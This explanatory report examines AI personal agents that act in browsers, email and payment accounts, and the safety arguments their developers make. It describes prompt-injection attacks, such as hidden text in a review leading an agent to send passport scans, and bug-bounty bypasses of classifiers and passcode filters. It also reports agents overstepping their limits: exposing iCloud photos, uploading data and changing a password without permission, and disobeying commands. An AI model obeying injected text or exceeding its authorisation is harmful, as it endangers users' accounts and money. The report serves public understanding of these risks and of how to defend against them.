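# AI agents in browsers, email and bank accounts: the developers' safety case and the question of accountability

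## What browser agents are and how they reached the market

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out a user's request by reading web pages, clicking, typing and submitting forms. A user can ask for groceries in ordinary words, and the agent opens the shop's website, fills the basket and goes to the checkout, using the same pages as a human customer. A personal agent is a browser agent that also has lasting access to its user's email, calendar, payment or other accounts and can work while the user is away. By early December 2026, OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic each offered a personal agent, some to the general public and some to a limited group of customers.

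The developers say these products are safe enough to sell, but concede that their safeguards do not remove every risk. Some companies whose sites and accounts the agents would use disagree. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent from shopping on its site, and The Paypers (2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase lets no outside agent act in a customer's account. There is also a dispute over who pays when an agent does the wrong thing.

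### The working loop

A browser agent consists of a model, which is a neural network that takes in text and images and produces text, and ordinary software that connects the model to a browser. The two work in a loop:

1. The user writes a request, such as a table for four on Friday evening. The software passes it to the model together with the developer's standing instructions.
2. The software captures the page now open in the browser and gives it to the model, as an image or as code.
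3. The model chooses one action: click here, type these words, scroll down, open that address.
4. The software carries out the action, and the page changes.
5. The software captures the changed page, the model chooses again, and so on until the model judges the task complete or needs the user.

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an early product built on this loop. Operator's model saw pages through screenshots and could take any action that a mouse and keyboard allow, so it needed no special connection to the sites it visited. OpenAI had trained it to handle buttons, menus and text fields through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for behaviour that leads to success. If a click had the wrong effect, the model could see this in the next screenshot and try to correct it. If it got stuck, it handed control back to the user.

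Other agents read a page's code instead of, or alongside, a picture of the page. A browser keeps a structured inventory of everything on a page, called the Document Object Model, and the software can give the model that inventory as text. The code specifies precisely where a button is and what it does, while a screenshot conveys layout and images better. Reading code matters for security because the code can contain text that never appears on screen, so an agent may take in words that its user cannot see.

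### Three ways into a user's accounts

How much good or harm an agent can do depends more on which accounts it can access than on the loop. Developers provide this access in three ways, and many current products combine them.

An agent may work inside the user's own browser, where the user has already signed in to email, shops and perhaps a bank. Anthropic's extension Claude in Chrome follows links, types and completes forms in the sessions the user already has open, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic abre Claude in Chrome a todos sus planes pagos* (2026). Google gave its agent Gemini Spark similar access in August 2026, saying that it can "use your logged-in accounts and saved passwords to handle tedious web errands" (quoted in Bonk, *Gemini Spark now has Chrome web-browsing capabilities*, 2026). Users have almost nothing to set up because they are already signed in. The drawback is that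 an agent on an errand about a restaurant can also reach a mailbox open in the same browser, unless the developer or the user sets limits.

Other agents have their own virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs in a data centre, with its own browser and storage. Meta's agent Muse works on such a machine. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that the machine also holds the user's data and the credentials for every service the user connects. OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet use the same design. An agent with a cloud computer keeps working after the user closes their laptop, and it does not access the files on that laptop unless the user connects them. However, the user must store passwords or sign-in tokens in the developer's system. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each say that the model itself never sees a password, because separate software fills it in. This prevents the model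 from repeating the password to someone else, but not from misusing the account once it is signed in.

In the remaining arrangement, the agent uses a connector, an approved software link that lets it use a service without operating the service's web pages. The agent sends a structured request, such as one for this week's appointments, and the service returns the data. Connectors make it easier to grant partial access. For example, Meta lets users decide whether Muse may only read their mail or may also send messages. The first option is a form of read-only access, which is permission to see account data without being able to change anything or move money.

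Connectors cover only the services for which someone has built one. The Indian Express reported that Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* gave more than 6,000 connectors for Duet. The web is much larger, so the agent needs a fallback. Anthropic let Claude control its users' computers in March 2026. Claude first looks for a suitable connector, such as those for Google Calendar or Slack, and operates the screen as a person would if it finds none (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Duet likewise uses its cloud browser for websites that have no connector (ETV Bharat, *Claude Duet*, 2026). Even a product whose developer advertises thousands of connectors therefore works as a browser agent when a task goes beyond them, without whatever protection the connectors gave.

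### Prompt injection, overreach and the safety case

Prompt injection is text placed in a page, email or file that an agent reads and then obeys as if it came from its user. An agent comparing hotels might read a hidden instruction in a guest review and send the user's travel documents to a stranger. This is possible because the model has to read a page to act on it. Anthropic, which offers a browser agent to all its paying customers, wrote in *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* that its safeguards "meaningfully reduce the risk but can't eliminate it", and recommended that users start on sites they trust.

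Overreach is when an agent goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed, without any attacker being involved. Reuters found an example in posts by Meta employees who were testing Muse, and The Straits Times carried the report as *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*. A tester wanted the agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and the agent got round its restrictions and exposed personal iCloud photos. A filter that removes hostile text from web pages would not have helped, because there was no hostile text. An agent can therefore be unsafe even if attacks on it rarely succeed.

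A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice comes from high-hazard industries such as nuclear power, offshore oil and the railways, where operators must meet any list of required features and also explain to a regulator why their installation is acceptably safe. The claim in a safety case states what is safe and under what conditions. The evidence consists of tests, analyses and operating records, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim.

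A very small safety case for a personal agent might consist of a claim, an argument and evidence. The claim is that the agent will not spend its user's money without consent. The argument is that the payment software releases funds only after the user confirms, and the agent cannot press the confirmation button itself. The evidence is that testers tried to get round the confirmation and failed. Someone could accept the test results and still reject the case. Users may confirm purchases without reading them, which would make confirmation poor proof of consent, and the testers may have given up sooner than a thief would. The claim also covers only spending, not other harms such as leaking the user's medical file.

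A safety case applies to a stated use in a stated setting, and developers of these products change both every few months. A convincing case for an agent that can only read a calendar is weak evidence that the same agent is safe after an update lets it pay bills.

### From research previews to personal agents

In 2024, Anthropic released computer use, a feature that let its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen. OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, by which time Google DeepMind also had a web-browsing assistant, Project Mariner, built on its Gemini 2.0 model. *Computer Use Gains Momentum*, an article on Operator's launch, compared the three and reported early users' complaint that Operator was sometimes less efficient than a person doing the same task.

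Operator was a cautious product, offered only as a research preview to Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI trained the agent to hand the browser back to the user whenever a site required a password or card details, and to decline banking transactions. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into its chatbot as ChatGPT agent. The sample requests in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) included planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients.

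In the same year several companies put agents into the browser itself. The search company Perplexity launched a browser called Comet in July 2025. OpenAI followed on 21 October with ChatGPT Atlas, a browser for Mac computers. Its "agent mode", open to paying subscribers, could carry out tasks on websites. Anthropic instead built an extension for Google's Chrome. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Claudeの拡張機能「Claude for Chrome」を本格提供 ブラウザ操作にも対応* (2025), the company released it to a small number of trusted users as a pilot in August 2025, to Max subscribers on 24 November and to all paid plans on 18 December. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would combine Atlas with the ChatGPT desktop app and its programming agent Codex, and it shut the browser down on 9 August 2026.

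Unlike these, the products of 2026 do not wait for a request. Part of the inspiration came from OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Moore (2026) reports in *'A new category of agents'* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented an always-on workplace agent called Scout at the company's Build conference and described the new class of product as "enterprise-grade Claws". Reuters likewise described Muse as modelled on OpenClaw. Google markets Gemini Spark as "your 24/7 personal AI agent" and by late July was widening access to it, according to Moon (2026) in *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant*.

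Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026, in the United States only, through its own app and WhatsApp. Muse can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate a bill. Before steps such as a purchase, it shows an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm the action. OpenAI presented its Dots agents at its developers' conference on 29 September. The Indian Express noted that they stumbled a few times in the live demonstrations. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most advanced models. When a Dot has no assignment, it does research in the background through the user's connected apps, and OpenAI limits it to read-only access while it does so.

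At first Dots were open only to Pro subscribers and some business customers. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended them to ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, and to subscribers in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, attributed the European delay to the time regulatory approvals took. By then a Dot could, with permission, sign in to websites with credentials from a password manager, whereas less than two years earlier OpenAI's agent had handed control back to the user at every login. A Dot could also pay through ChatGPT Wallet, a service OpenAI had built with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) adds that the user confirms every payment and that Wallet works only in the United States for now.

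Microsoft has moved more slowly and sells to employers. Dawn.fi's *Microsoft esitteli uudenlaisen tekoälyagentin* (2026) covered its September announcement renaming Scout as Autopilot. On 17 November, Microsoft opened early access to some business customers in the United States. Autopilot follows up emails, watches discussion channels and chases colleagues for progress reports over days or weeks. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which some reports call SpaceXAI, has a personal agent named Grok Bot. Spear Street Technology, a young company, launched Instinct, a concierge that users reach by text message, earlier in 2026 by invitation only.

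Anthropic, which has a reputation as a latecomer to personal agents, now offers several products that can browse the web or work with personal accounts. Claude in Chrome became generally available on all paid plans on 26 August 2026, and Anthropic announced a built-in browser for Claude's desktop app the same day. The company's help centre still labelled Claude in Chrome a beta the next day. Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal agent, came out on 21 October as a research preview with a waiting list, for Pro and Max subscribers in the United States. Anthropic aims it at professionals and small-business owners and admits that it is weaker at personal errands such as booking tickets. On 5 November, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026), the company began a separate beta called Personal Finance, in which American subscribers can link bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts and ask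 Claude about their balances and spending. Duet can buy things through the payment services Link and Shop Pay. However, The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that Duet may not move money between accounts or trade stocks, even if the user approves.

### The pressure to compete

Muse's early downloads showed how large the market might be. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated 730,000 downloads in the first five days, and on 18 September Muse passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Within 40 days of launch it had more than 10 million American downloads, a mark only 11 other apps had reached in that time, according to Sensor Tower figures in EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026).

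These numbers are estimates, and they count installations rather than people who have given an agent access to their email. Sensor Tower put retention after seven days at 30%. Meta also advertised heavily, devoting an estimated 23% of its advertising spending to Muse in September and 39% in the first part of October. IBTimes Australia's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Tops 3.4 Million Downloads and Hits No. 1* cites a survey of 1,500 American consumers by the investment bank Oppenheimer, in which 58% said they would not share passwords with any AI agent. Only 8% would trust Meta with their passwords, compared with 30% for Google. More than 100 million people pay for OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the December expansion made Dots available to many of them, but that figure includes subscribers to every plan and doesn't show how many use a Dot.

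Investors were less hesitant. Meta's shares rose by more than 10% in one week of September, and Spear Street Technology reached a valuation of $10 billion the same month, while Instinct was still new and invitation-only. Bank shares came under pressure because investors thought agents would move customers' savings to wherever they earned more interest. Youssef Squali, an analyst at Truist Securities, doubted that Meta could keep its lead and expected Google and OpenAI to copy Meta within "a couple weeks". OpenAI released Dots within days of his remark being published, though it must have started building them well before then.

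Prices have fallen so far that cost is hardly a barrier for consumers. Most people can use Muse without paying, and TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists the paid plans at $20 and $100 a month. Dots come with the $20 ChatGPT plan and Duet with an existing Claude subscription. Microsoft instead charges employers by use. It estimates that an Autopilot uses 5,000 to 10,000 credits a month for light work such as sorting email and more than 40,000 for full-time work, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？* (2026).

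Meta expects to recover its costs through transaction fees. On 23 September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Muse would stay free for a large amount of use and that over time "we will profit by taking a small fee from transactions" (quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses*). The merchant would pay the fee, according to Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing*, and Muse carries no advertising. Meta is also considering a fee when Muse saves a user money. Under the merchant-fee plan, Meta earns nothing when a shop turns the agent away or the user abandons the checkout, so it has a financial reason to want every shop to admit agents and to keep interruptions few. It also has a reason to avoid scandals, because a user who has lost money to a faulty agent will probably not let it shop again. Until fees come in, it is hard to tell which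 incentive is stronger.

Convenience is already a selling point. In its December announcement, OpenAI promoted the improved Dots as "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", while still checking before important actions (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users*, 2026). The main new feature in the August release of Claude in Chrome was a mode that lets the agent proceed without asking before each step.

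Despite the competition, Meta put off the release of Muse in April to make it more secure, Vishal Shah, the company's vice-president of AI products, told Reuters. He said the extra work had allowed it to "cross the threshold" of Meta's minimum requirements for safety, security, privacy and performance. A delay of some five months in such a market is a commercial disadvantage, and Meta's willingness to accept it is some evidence that developers take these risks seriously. But Meta both set the threshold and judged that Muse had met it. In the week of the launch, employees were still reporting that the agent had uploaded sensitive information without permission, and one who had set it to watch for scarce tickets found that it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes. Shah said it was "impossible to say that there is never going to be a mistake", and based his case for Muse's safety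 on the design of the system.

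## What the developers say makes their agents safe enough

Shah's defence of Muse is a short version of an argument that all the large developers make. They accept that a web page or an email will sometimes fool the model, but argue that the product around the model keeps the damage small. No developer appears to have published the whole argument as a safety case, so readers have to assemble it from launch announcements, engineering posts and model reports, which different teams wrote for different purposes.

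### The argument in four claims

The main claim is that the agent is safe enough for consumers to connect it to their accounts. Four other claims support it:

1. Resistance: the model usually ignores instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads.
2. Containment: when an attacker does fool the model, the surrounding system limits what the agent can reach, send or spend.
3. Approval: the user confirms the actions that matter before the agent takes them.
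4. Repair: the developer detects failures and fixes them before they do much harm.

OpenAI's January 2025 *Operator System Card* describes a "multi-layered approach" in which the agent refuses high-risk tasks and asks for confirmation before critical actions, while other systems monitor for threats.

Layers are attractive because their failure rates multiply. Suppose a hostile page misleads the model with probability *m*, containment then fails to stop the resulting action with probability *c*, and the user approves it with probability *a*. The page then causes harm with probability *m* × *c* × *a*. With invented figures of 1 in 100 for *m*, 1 in 10 for *c* and 1 in 2 for *a*, the result is 1 in 2,000, far lower than the failure rate of any single layer.

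The multiplication is valid only if *c* and *a* are measured on the hard cases, in which the earlier layers have already failed. Text that deceives the model may also deceive a second model checking it, and a user who sees a plausible but false description of an action will probably approve it. If *c* rises to 1 in 2 and *a* to 9 in 10 in these cases, about 1 hostile page in 220 causes harm. Some actions also bypass a layer. For example, an agent that types private data into a form on a site the user has already allowed may not trigger an approval prompt, in which case *a* is 1.

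The argument applies less well to overreach, because an agent that resists manipulation can still exceed its instructions. The developer has to rely on training the model to stay within them, and on containment and approval when that training fails.

Most of the published support for the four claims consists of descriptions of design. A description establishes what the developer intends to happen, while tests and operating records are needed to establish how often it does happen. The main safeguards are as follows:

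| | Muse | Dots | Gemini in Chrome | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Training; separate classifiers | Training against attacks, as OpenAI described it for Atlas | Classifier for hostile text | Training; classifiers |
| Containment | Isolated machine; Sentinel; hidden passwords | Cloud computer; read-only background research; hidden passwords | Second model that checks actions; limits on sites | Site permissions; blocked categories of site |
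| Approval | Before emails and purchases | Built-in and custom rules; every Wallet payment | Before purchases and other sensitive steps | Before high-risk actions, unless the user chooses otherwise |
| Repair | Bounties of up to $300,000 | Automated search for attacks, then retraining | Automated attack tests; bounties | Attack tests; gradual release |

### Muse

Sheasha (2026), a vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, set out Meta's engineering argument in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* on the day of the launch. Sheasha wrote that the team had used the agent since early 2026 and that letting it run unattended in their own inboxes "didn't always work out as planned". Meta trained the model to be aware of prompt injection but designed the system on the assumption that the agent may be under attack anyway, so most of the case for Muse concerns containment.

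Each user's Muse has its own virtual machine, which Meta divides in two. The agent's software, the user's working files and every tool the agent runs are in a sealed compartment, which Sheasha calls the runtime cell. Because the agent handles web pages and emails from strangers there, Meta keeps what an attacker would most want, the services that guard passwords and check for danger, outside the cell. A program with full administrator rights inside the cell has only the rights of an ordinary user outside it. The cell also has its own file system and network connection, and a filter restricts the requests it can make to the core of the operating system.

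A second barrier around the virtual machine separates each user's Muse from other users and from Meta's own systems. Meta engineers found flaws in it several weeks before the launch. UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch*, citing internal documents and messages seen by 404 Media, reports that at least one flaw could have let an ordinary Muse user reach confidential Meta databases. Some flaws were in the Linux virtualisation software that Muse depends on. Several teams worked nights and weekends on fixes. An anonymous source at Meta called the result hasty and insufficiently thought out, and said that many leading engineers considered a major data breach inevitable. That is one person's judgement, and a rush of security work before a large launch is common. The episode supports the claim that Meta finds and repairs faults, but it also means that the isolation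 was incomplete until shortly before launch.

The Sentinel is a separate program that checks outgoing traffic from Muse, Meta's agent. "Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it," Meta wrote in its launch announcement. The Sentinel asks the user for permission when necessary, and Muse cannot override it. If malicious instructions in a hotel review cause Muse to try to send a passport scan to a stranger, the Sentinel still has to approve the request before it leaves the machine.

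A legitimate request can look very similar to a malicious one. Hotels do ask for passport scans, and a check that blocked every such message would make the agent useless for travel. The Sentinel has to judge from context, and it can block a legitimate message or let a harmful one through. The launch announcement does not give a rate for either error. Meta calls the Sentinel an agent, which suggests that a model makes at least some of its decisions, and an attacker may be able to mislead that model too. The outgoing check is especially important because Muse can write its own connectors for services that Meta has not yet covered, and Meta cannot review those connectors in advance.

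Passwords have stronger protection because their security does not depend on a model's judgement. AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant* describes a service outside the agent's reach that stores the real passwords and sign-in tokens, while the agent works with substitutes. When a request leaves the machine, the service replaces the substitute with the real credential. Similarly, Link, a service from the payment company Stripe, generates a card number for a single approved transaction, so the agent never handles the user's actual card. Anthropic argues in an engineering post about its own agents that credentials which never enter the agent's environment cannot leak from it, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or the model itself.

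However, people also receive secrets by email, such as the one-time passcodes many sites send to confirm a login, and an agent that reads the mailbox could read them. Meta filters these codes out of messages before they reach Muse. A researcher found that specially formatted text could get past the filter, and Meta paid $90,000 for the report, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. Filtering is less reliable than keeping secrets in a separate store because it depends on recognising them in ordinary text, which can fail.

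Meta also runs safety classifiers outside the cell. These are models that sort the main model's inputs and outputs into categories to identify threats such as prompt injection. Because they run separately, an attacker who has taken control of the agent cannot simply switch them off.

Another $90,000 report described a malicious web page that caused Muse to take actions its safeguards should have blocked. Meta said its classifiers now detect the original technique and 100 variations of it. As eWEEK noted, Meta supplied neither independent validation nor a false-positive rate, the share of harmless pages that the classifiers wrongly flag. The false-positive rate matters because a classifier that flagged every page would also catch all 101 attacks. Meta's classifiers are presumably much more selective than that, but the published figure doesn't show how selective.

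Meta relies on approval prompts that Muse shows before sensitive steps. Muse also keeps a complete record of what it has done and plans to do, and users choose which apps to connect and can withdraw access at any time. In its launch documents, Meta offers the prompts themselves as evidence that they protect users. Testing whether people read them carefully enough for that would require experiments on users.

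Consumers may also want protection from Meta. At launch, company policy restricted employees' access to the data on a user's virtual machine, but encryption did not block that access. Meta promised to release a version called Muse Confidential VM later in 2026, in which only the user would hold the encryption key, and recruited Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging service Signal, to design it. AI Central reported that Meta also promised, without giving dates, to publish the design and submit it to independent security audits. An independent audit would be better evidence than anything Meta offered for Muse at launch.

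The repair claim has the most concrete support. Meta pays outside researchers to report security flaws through a bug bounty programme, which was private until Meta opened it to everyone on the day of the launch. It pays up to $300,000 for a report, and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. A company would be unlikely to offer so much for such injections if it expected them to be easy. By 2 November Meta had received more than 630 reports, accepted 64 as valid and paid about $1.2 million.

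The only $300,000 payment disclosed so far was for a conventional software fault. After Meta rearranged some of its servers, a system accepted outside requests as if they were internal. About four months before the launch, a researcher used this fault to reach conversations and access tokens on machines that Meta employees were using to test Muse. Meta shut down the service and fixed the fault. It has not disclosed how many machines were exposed, what the tokens would have allowed or whether it revoked them. Resistance to prompt injection would not have helped, because the researcher did not need to deceive the model.

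A bounty programme is good evidence that particular faults existed but weak evidence of how many remain. Sixty-four valid findings could mean that researchers have found nearly all the faults or only a small fraction of them. A fall in serious reports while researchers kept up the same effort would be more reassuring, but Meta's totals are not broken down by date.

A developer's response to a reported flaw can also fall short of a full repair. In September, an outside researcher reported a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including the emails and files on it. Meta initially rated it at the third-highest of five severity levels. The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* says that the company responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. A warning is useful, but it leaves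 users to do part of the work of containing the agent. Reuters later asked about further faults, and Meta described them as "isolated incidents", according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*. Outsiders could test that description only if Meta published both the number of incidents and the number of tasks.

### Dots

OpenAI varies what a Dot may do according to who started the work. During background research, the Dot can only read. It cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser. The tools enforce this limit, so it does not depend on the model's judgement. A hostile email might lead the Dot to try to forward a tax return, but the Dot would have no tool for sending it.

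A Dot with read-only access can still take in hostile text, though. Because Dots carry context from one conversation to the next, an instruction picked up during background research could influence a Dot later, when it is working on an assignment and can act. Testing only the read-only mode would miss such a delayed attack.

For assigned work, Dots start with built-in rules about when to act alone and when to ask, and users can add their own, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. A cautious user can require approval for every outgoing email. Because custom rules make the strength of the approval safeguards vary between users, OpenAI's safety case would have to hold for people who never open the settings. Users can check what a Dot is doing on its cloud computer at any time. They can also connect it to their own PC and let it take control there, which gives up much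 of the isolation the cloud computer provided.

Ortiz reported that the passwords Dots use stay hidden from the model and, since December, can come from ChatGPT's own password manager or 1Password. Wallet requires confirmation of every payment, which is easier to defend than letting the agent decide which payments are important.

OpenAI's fullest explanation of how it trains agents to resist prompt injection concerns an earlier product, the browser Atlas. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle in which an automated attacker searches for prompt injections that work and OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to ignore them. Engineers also use the record of each attack to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model, and they add techniques seen in real attacks to the cycle. OpenAI had already sent one retrained model to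 all Atlas users when it published the post.

OpenAI said it wanted people to be able to trust the agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". It also wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the nature of the problem made firm guarantees difficult. These statements are compatible, since people trust colleagues who can occasionally be deceived. But an attack that works on one copy of a widely used agent may work on many others before the developer can retrain the model, whereas a colleague's mistakes usually affect only one office.

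The same post advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts unless a task required them, and to avoid broad requests such as asking it to review their emails and do whatever was needed. Less than a year later, OpenAI was selling Dots, an agent designed for almost the opposite kind of use. The company says Dots can handle nearly anything and bring finished work before the user thinks to ask for it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* noted that personal agents, including Dots, work best when users give them broad access to their data, apps and accounts.

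OpenAI can reasonably answer that the model is newer, background research is read-only, and Wallet asks for confirmation before it pays. These changes might make the old advice unnecessary. To show that they do, OpenAI would need to compare the risk of giving a Dot broad access with the risk of using the logged-out agent it used to recommend. The safeguards it announced at the launch of Dots, as quoted by Engadget and The Indian Express, did not include such a comparison.

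### Gemini in Chrome and Claude in Chrome

When an agent works in the user's own browser, the developer cannot use a separate machine to keep it away from the accounts already open there. Google and Anthropic instead restrict what the agent may do inside the browser.

Google described its design for Gemini in Chrome in December 2025. One model reads the pages and plans the next action, and a second model checks whether the action serves the user's request. The second model receives a description of the proposed action but not the page itself, so text hidden on the page cannot reach it directly. If the user has asked for a train timetable and the first model proposes to open the user's bank's website, the second model should reject the action.

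Because the second model is isolated, it also has less information. For example, an agent looking for a cheap kettle might propose to buy one from a fraudulent shop. The purchase fits the request, and the signs of fraud may be visible only on the page that the second model cannot see. This check is therefore better suited to catching actions unrelated to the task than bad choices within it.

Google also limits which sites the agent may read for a given task, and on which of those it may also click and type. For a grocery order, the agent might read a recipe site and fill a basket at the supermarket's site, but be unable to open the user's email in another tab. The protection is weaker when the hostile text and the valuable account are on the same site. A webmail page contains both messages from strangers and the button that sends mail, so an agent that has to reply to email needs access to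 both. Google also has the agent ask the user to confirm before purchases and other sensitive steps. Google published this design about eight months before it let Gemini Spark use people's signed-in accounts in Chrome, so a safety case for Spark would have to show which of the safeguards still apply.

Anthropic relies more on permissions for Claude in Chrome. Users decide which sites the agent may work on and can withdraw permission later. In the August 2025 pilot, Anthropic blocked the agent from whole categories of sites, including financial services. Classifiers look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data, and the agent asks before high-risk actions such as publishing or making a purchase.

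Blocking a category of sites is crude, because the agent can't do anything useful on them, but it works even if an attacker has completely deceived the model, provided that Anthropic has classified the site correctly. Site permissions give a weaker assurance because a user may grant access to a site without considering what strangers can write on it. Since August 2026, users have been able to let Claude in Chrome proceed without asking before each step. For those who choose that mode, the safety case has to rely mainly on the other layers.

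In its engineering post, Anthropic recommends setting a hard boundary on what an agent can reach, using isolated machines, limits on file access and controls on outgoing traffic. This approach suits Claude Duet, which works on a cloud computer, better than Claude in Chrome, which works in the user's own browser. There, the agent can use sessions where the user is already logged in, which give it much the same access as a password would.

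### Thresholds and release decisions

No developer appears to have published a numerical threshold for releasing a personal agent, such as a maximum attack success rate or a maximum number of unauthorised actions per thousand tasks. Developers have published release rules for the underlying models, but these cover other dangers.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) rates the model as low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would deploy only a model that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. The model scored medium for persuasion and low for the rest, so it qualified. The card also lists prompt injection and ordinary mistakes as areas of risk but does not include them on the scorecard, so this rule alone would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing an agent that often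 followed malicious instructions on web pages.

Meta's model reports have a similar scope. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* assesses the first model behind the public version of Muse for chemical and biological misuse, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta found the remaining risks acceptable for deployment within Meta AI, its general assistant. It treated the model's broader behaviour as relevant to safety but outside the framework for catastrophic risks. A finding that a chatbot will not help someone make a weapon is valuable, but it does little to help people decide whether to give an agent access to their email.

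In October Meta released a successor, Muse Wonder, and published a model card for it. Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model reached its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse, but judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with safeguards in place. It also recommended human confirmation before irreversible actions. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) quotes Meta calling Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date" and saying a full report on additional safety evaluations would follow "soon". Developers could already use the model, and Meta planned to bring it to Muse, beginning with subscribers. Evidence about Muse running on Muse Spark does not automatically apply to Muse running on a different model.

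Shah said Muse had crossed a "threshold", which is a separate, internal standard for the product. The account in The Straits Times gives no figures for it. The standard might have been a maximum failure rate, a requirement to fix every known serious fault, or a judgement by senior staff, and these would provide very different levels of assurance.

According to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*, Zuckerberg met two senior executives in August, when the rival agent Instinct was becoming popular. Three people with knowledge of the meeting said he declared Meta's agent, Muse, ready despite the risks. Two of them said the executives knew of safety concerns from recent tests, including a case in which Muse had changed a user's password without permission. In earlier tests with employees, the agent had occasionally disobeyed commands or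 led people to buy from fraudulent websites. A Meta spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct had prompted the release and pointed out that it had been delayed for months.

Both accounts could be partly true. Meta did hold Muse back for security work, but competition may have determined when the delay ended. Hiding a password from the model protects it from theft. In the password incident, however, it evidently did not prevent the agent from changing one. A published threshold would let outsiders see whether Meta had fixed the cause, judged the incident rare enough to accept, or not counted it.

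On Monday 28 September, an OpenAI safety executive announced that the company was holding back its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had narrowly missed the bar for "staying within scope and authorization". The next day OpenAI launched Dots on the earlier GPT-6 Astra. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported both events and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the withheld model was "a little bit worse on a few of the evals we look at".

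A developer can consistently withhold one model and launch a product on another. Withholding the model is some of the best evidence that a developer has a standard for overreach and will accept a commercial cost to enforce it. It also shows that a newer model can be worse at staying within its authority, so developers cannot assume general progress will solve the problem.

But OpenAI did not say where the bar was or how far above it GPT-6 Astra had scored. If the two models differed only slightly, as Altman's remark suggests, the model in Dots may have passed by a small margin. Or GPT-6 Astra may comfortably pass the few evaluations on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse. The scores would settle this, but they would describe only the model, and the product's safety also depends on the tools the model can use. An overreaching model can do much less damage with read-only tools than with access to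 a user's email and Wallet.

OpenAI gave mainly practical reasons for limiting access to Dots and then expanding it. Altman told Ortiz in September that the agents needed a lot of computing power, and that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people used them. When OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers in December, it said the agents had become more efficient. A gradual release can produce good safety evidence if the developer decides beforehand what it must observe before admitting more people. OpenAI did not mention a safety result as the condition for this expansion.

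### What remains undisclosed

The developers have disclosed different things. Meta has explained much of Muse's architecture and described several of the flaws it paid researchers for finding. OpenAI has published system cards for Operator and its successor. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the agent as a combination of a browser, a terminal and connectors, so it covers something closer to what a customer uses than a report on the model alone would. Google has described how it divides the work among its checks. Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser agent, which are the kind of evidence most needed to support the claim that agents resist attacks.

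The 2025 AI Agent Index, an independent academic survey of deployed agents published in February 2026, found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents it covered. It came out before Muse, Dots and Claude Duet, so it does not show whether disclosure is better for current products.

In April, Meta published its framework for the most capable models and promised to explain its deployment decisions in its reports and admit where its evaluations had fallen short. A personal agent would be a good subject for such a report. A complete safety case for Muse or Dots would specify the product version, the accounts it may use and the settings most customers have. It would include the failure rate of each layer when the earlier layers have already failed, and the threshold the developer chose before testing. It would also specify which product changes require new tests.

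Developers may object that such details would help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold the text of a successful attack or the exact rules of a filter, but a weaker one to withhold failure rates and release thresholds, which do not reveal how to carry out an attack. A developer that considered even those too sensitive could show them to an independent auditor and let the auditor publish a conclusion.

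## What theory and system design can guarantee

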